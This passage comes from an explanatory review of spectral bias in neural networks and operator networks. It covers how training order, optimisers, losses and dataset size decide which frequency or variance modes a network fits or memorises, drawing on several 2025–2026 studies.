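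Ainslie and colleagues then trained five models with Adam for 12,000 steps. Two were Fourier neural operators, which transform the input into waves, apply trainable weights to each wave separately, and transform the result back. Two were ordinary dense networks acting on the 128 values. One of each pair was nonlinear. The fifth had a single trainable multiplier for each of the first 32 waves. The table gives the typical size of the final error under smooth forcing and shows how the error varied with wavenumber.

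| Model | Error, smooth forcing | Shape of the error, smooth forcing | White forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 multipliers | Only the missing waves | Zero up to wavenumber 32 | Only the missing waves |
| Fourier operator, linear | 0.000036 | Different at each wavenumber | Still improving at the end |
| Fourier operator, nonlinear | 0.000033 | Almost flat | Stopped improving early |
| Dense network, linear | 0.00026 | Flat | Correct to machine precision |
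| Dense network, nonlinear | 0.000042 | Flat | Stopped improving early |

Under smooth forcing, both dense networks had about the same error at every wavenumber beyond the lowest few, while the amplitude of the true solution falls as 1/k⁴ from about 0.1 at wavenumber 1. The next table uses the nonlinear dense network's error, taken as constant across wavenumbers.

| Wavenumber | True amplitude | Error | Relative error |
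|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.000042 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.0063 | 0.000042 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.00016 | 0.000042 | 26% |
| 7 | 0.000042 | 0.000042 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.000010 | 0.000042 | 415% |

The absolute error is the same at every wavenumber k, but the relative error grows as k⁴, and beyond wavenumber 7 the network's output is mostly error. Under white forcing the true amplitude falls only as 1/k², so the relative error grows as k² and the network looks much less biased. In the dense networks, the error at all wavenumbers where it exceeds the true amplitude reached its final level at the same training step. In the Fourier operators, that step varied by a factor of about ten across these wavenumbers.

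HealDA's result doesn't have this problem, because Gupta and colleagues plotted the error itself and compared training and test error at the same wavenumber.

### Modes that are not waves

The flat error comes from the modes of the kernel K that governs training. Ainslie and colleagues computed K for the updates Adam actually makes in the last steps of training, instead of assuming a very wide network with a fixed kernel. In every model that stopped improving, most of the remaining error was in modes with small or zero eigenvalues, as the usual theory predicts. But in the dense networks, each of these modes was a mixture of about 43 of the 128 waves rather than a single wave, as would be expected of directions chosen at random. Error left in such a mode is spread over all the wavenumbers, so no wavenumber has its own learning speed.

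In the nonlinear dense network, the slow modes existed only because training examples share parameters, so correcting the error on one example disturbs the fit to the others. When Ainslie and colleagues removed this coupling from their calculation, less than 0.1% of the squared error remained in the slowest modes. An analysis that treated each example separately would have missed the source of the error.

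Ainslie and colleagues drew new forcings at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise, and their results concern only the order of learning and the error that remains. They also tested only one linear equation on a small grid. Still, their results give good reason to be suspicious of any claim about spectral bias that rests only on relative error.

### Overfitting that spectral bias doesn't explain

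Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, looked for spectral bias in a network that did overfit. A deep operator network, or DeepONet, has a trunk, which supplies a set of basic patterns, and a branch, which computes how much of each pattern to use for a given input function. They replaced the trunk with the patterns that explain most of the variation in the training solutions, ordered by how much each explains. This let them measure the training and test error of each pattern's coefficient separately.

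They could also estimate each coefficient's function frequency, which is how quickly the coefficient varies as the input function changes. For the Korteweg–de Vries and Burgers equations, which describe waves and shocks in fluids, the coefficients with higher estimated frequencies had larger errors. The errors were large on both training and test data, so the network had failed to learn these coefficients rather than memorising them.

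The network overfitted on a third equation, which describes a substance that drifts and spreads. Its test error was about the same for every pattern, and the estimated frequencies hardly varied. Heinlein and Taraz conclude that an explanation of this overfitting based on spectral bias "cannot be given". This does not show that spectral bias plays no part, because their estimates of frequency are rough and they have no reliable way to compare frequencies between equations whose inputs have different numbers of coordinates. All the coefficients for this equation might therefore have high frequencies. They suggest, but did not test, that the network overfitted because it had 20 outputs and the solutions are combinations of exactly 20 patterns, so nothing forced it to find a simpler rule.

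The size of a pattern mattered at least as much as its frequency. A pattern's contribution to the training error is proportional to its variance, so gradient descent reduced the error of only about the ten largest patterns, while Adam learned about 30. On the smallest patterns, the network trained with gradient descent did worse than predicting zero.

Heinlein and Taraz then changed the loss so that every pattern counted equally. Gradient descent now fitted the small patterns well on the training data, but the test error on them stayed close to that of predicting zero, so almost all of the improvement was memorisation. Gradient descent had its lowest test error with an intermediate weighting, while Adam did best with the ordinary loss.

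Sharing parameters between patterns helped here. Giving each coefficient its own small network, with the same total number of parameters, lowered the training error but slightly raised the test error. The overfitting occurred in the small patterns.

### Optimisers and losses that change the order

Plain gradient descent learns each mode at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue λ. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that also rescale each step using an estimate of the curvature of the loss. In a very wide network, the Levenberg–Marquardt method learns a mode at the speed λ/(μ + λ), where the user chooses the constant μ. The Gauss–Newton method learns every mode above a small cutoff at the same speed and does not learn the rest. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, gradient descent learns the first mode 100 times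 as fast as the second. Levenberg–Marquardt with μ = 0.01 learns it about twice as fast, and Gauss–Newton learns both at the same speed if they are above the cutoff. When Jiang and colleagues fitted a network to a sum of three sine waves, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell at nearly the same rate under Gauss–Newton, at least until the network's kernel began to change.

This is useful if the data have no noise, as in many scientific simulations. With noisy data it removes the protection that early stopping relies on. In the hundred-point example, with five signal modes and an average squared signal of 1, gradient descent stopped at the best step has an error on fresh targets of 1.048. Gauss–Newton would fit the same fraction s of all 100 modes, signal and noise alike, which gives an error of

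(1 − s)² + s² + 1.

The lowest value is 1.5, when s is one half, so the best stopping time would leave more than ten times as much excess error.

Jiang and colleagues found that their curvature-based methods often generalised worse than ordinary ones. When a transformer was trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, Gauss–Newton reached 45% accuracy on held-out examples and Adam reached 100%. On handwritten digits, however, 2,000 steps of Levenberg–Marquardt followed by 20,000 steps of AdamW, a version of Adam, did at least as well on new images as AdamW alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that curvature-based methods keep the network too close to its fixed-kernel behaviour, in which it learns no new features.

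Both tasks were examples of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later, with little further change in the training loss. The network therefore learns the part that generalises after it has fitted the training data. Levenberg–Marquardt shortened the delay, so the order of learning depended on the optimiser as well as on the network and the data.

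Adam also rescales steps, but separately for each parameter. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence*, a 2026 paper on a second-order optimiser, repeats the common view that Adam still fits low frequencies first because it uses no curvature. Ainslie and colleagues give a more specific reason for the problem they studied. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a tiny constant. By the end of training, more than 93% of the parameters in their nonlinear networks had gradients smaller than that constant. Adam was therefore dividing their steps by nearly the same number, and the differences between modes remained.

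The benefit of a better optimiser also depends on the architecture. *RepNN* (2026) reports that replacing Adam with SOAP, which estimates some curvature, cut the test error of a modified DeepONet from 0.0149 to 0.00154. The same change reduced a Fourier neural operator's error only from 0.0277 to 0.0247.

A loss that weights high frequencies heavily enough can make a network learn them before low frequencies, as Yu and colleagues' theory predicts. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025) solves the Poisson equation with a loss that measures how far the output is from satisfying the equation. The equation contains second derivatives, so an error at wavenumber 36 adds about 1.7 million times as much to the loss as an equal error at wavenumber 1. The error at wavenumber 36 fell first, and the error at wavenumber 1 was still large after 3,000 passes.

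Other losses compare the amplitudes at each frequency. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2026), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, repeated Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with ten sine waves, using different amplitudes. They added a term that penalises any departure from 1 in the ratio of predicted to true amplitude at each frequency, so weak waves count as much as strong ones. The final squared error was 0.018, compared with 0.202 for the ordinary loss. The targets had no noise, and on noisy data a loss like this would push the network to reproduce the noise's spectrum.

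### Where the frequency account holds

Ainslie and colleagues say the usual account of spectral bias is correct when each mode of the kernel is a single wave and the waves have different eigenvalues. Their linear Fourier operator under smooth forcing satisfies both conditions. Its eigenvalues fell by about ten orders of magnitude from the lowest wavenumber to the highest, and the error at each wavenumber decayed at its own rate. The conditions also hold for the circle with evenly spread inputs and, approximately, for networks that map pixel coordinates to colours. In these problems, the models learn low frequencies first, and the theory gives the learning times.

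The frequency account also has a wider defence, because most natural data have less variance in their fine detail. Learning in order of variance therefore often looks like learning in order of frequency, and stopping training early leaves out mostly fine detail either way. Heinlein and Taraz separated the two with artificial data. When all the patterns had nearly the same variance, the coefficients with low function frequencies had smaller errors, whether they belonged to the first patterns or the last. When the first pattern had about 55 times the variance of the fifth, the network eventually learned the high-frequency coefficients of the high-variance patterns too. So function frequency has its own effect, but a large enough difference in variance can overcome it.

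A network's modes depend on its architecture. Xiao (2021), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, showed that the modes of very wide dense networks are organised by frequency alone, while those of convolutional networks also depend on the distance between the input points that interact. A convolutional network can therefore learn rapidly varying functions of neighbouring pixels much earlier than a dense network would. This agrees with the Paris experiment, in which a convolutional network learned the fine temperature detail from a single patch.

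These results are easier to describe in terms of modes than frequencies. The kernel account of early stopping doesn't require the modes to be waves, and it explains both the dense networks' flat error and the sine-wave experiments. However, it doesn't provide a way to tell from a picture of the error which modes contain memorised detail.

### Which detail a dataset leaves undetermined

Early-stopping theory gave the best fraction of a mode to fit as g²/(g² + σ²), where g² is the mode's squared signal. This doesn't depend on frequency or on the order of learning. If the mode adds v to the variance of the targets and the dataset has n independent examples of it, g² is about nv. So a dataset leaves a piece of structure largely undetermined when

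nv < σ².

Here σ² includes both the noise and any signal that the dataset can't resolve. n counts the independent occurrences of the relationship, which can be very different from the number of stored examples. For a temperature offset specific to a place, n is the number of places. For the effect of a slope on temperature, it is roughly the number of different slopes.

The table applies the rule to HealDA's two counts, 7,300 global patterns and 3.7 million local ones, and shows the best fraction to fit for three signal strengths.

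| v as a share of σ² | 7,300 examples | 3.7 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The network can barely distinguish the weakest global relationships from noise, but it easily learns local ones of the same strength. With enough parameters and training time, a network will fit both.

The second condition is that the training inputs must distinguish the structure from anything else that would produce the same targets. Otherwise the answer can be ambiguous even when nv is large. The eight-point example had no noise, but frequencies 1 and 9 agreed at every point. Similarly, in the Seine case, position and water coincided throughout the training patch. A map of the water separated them, which more maps of that patch would not have done.

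Both conditions depend on quantities that nobody knows exactly, so the rule is mostly useful for deciding what to measure. The test that Nikolaou and Garnier-Brun and colleagues used, which compares models trained on separate halves of the data, can be applied to one scale or pattern at a time. The data probably determine the details on which the models agree, but not those on which they differ. The halves should come from different weeks for global weather maps and from different places for downscaling. If both halves of the Paris data had come from the same patch, both networks would have drawn the same river in the wrong place.
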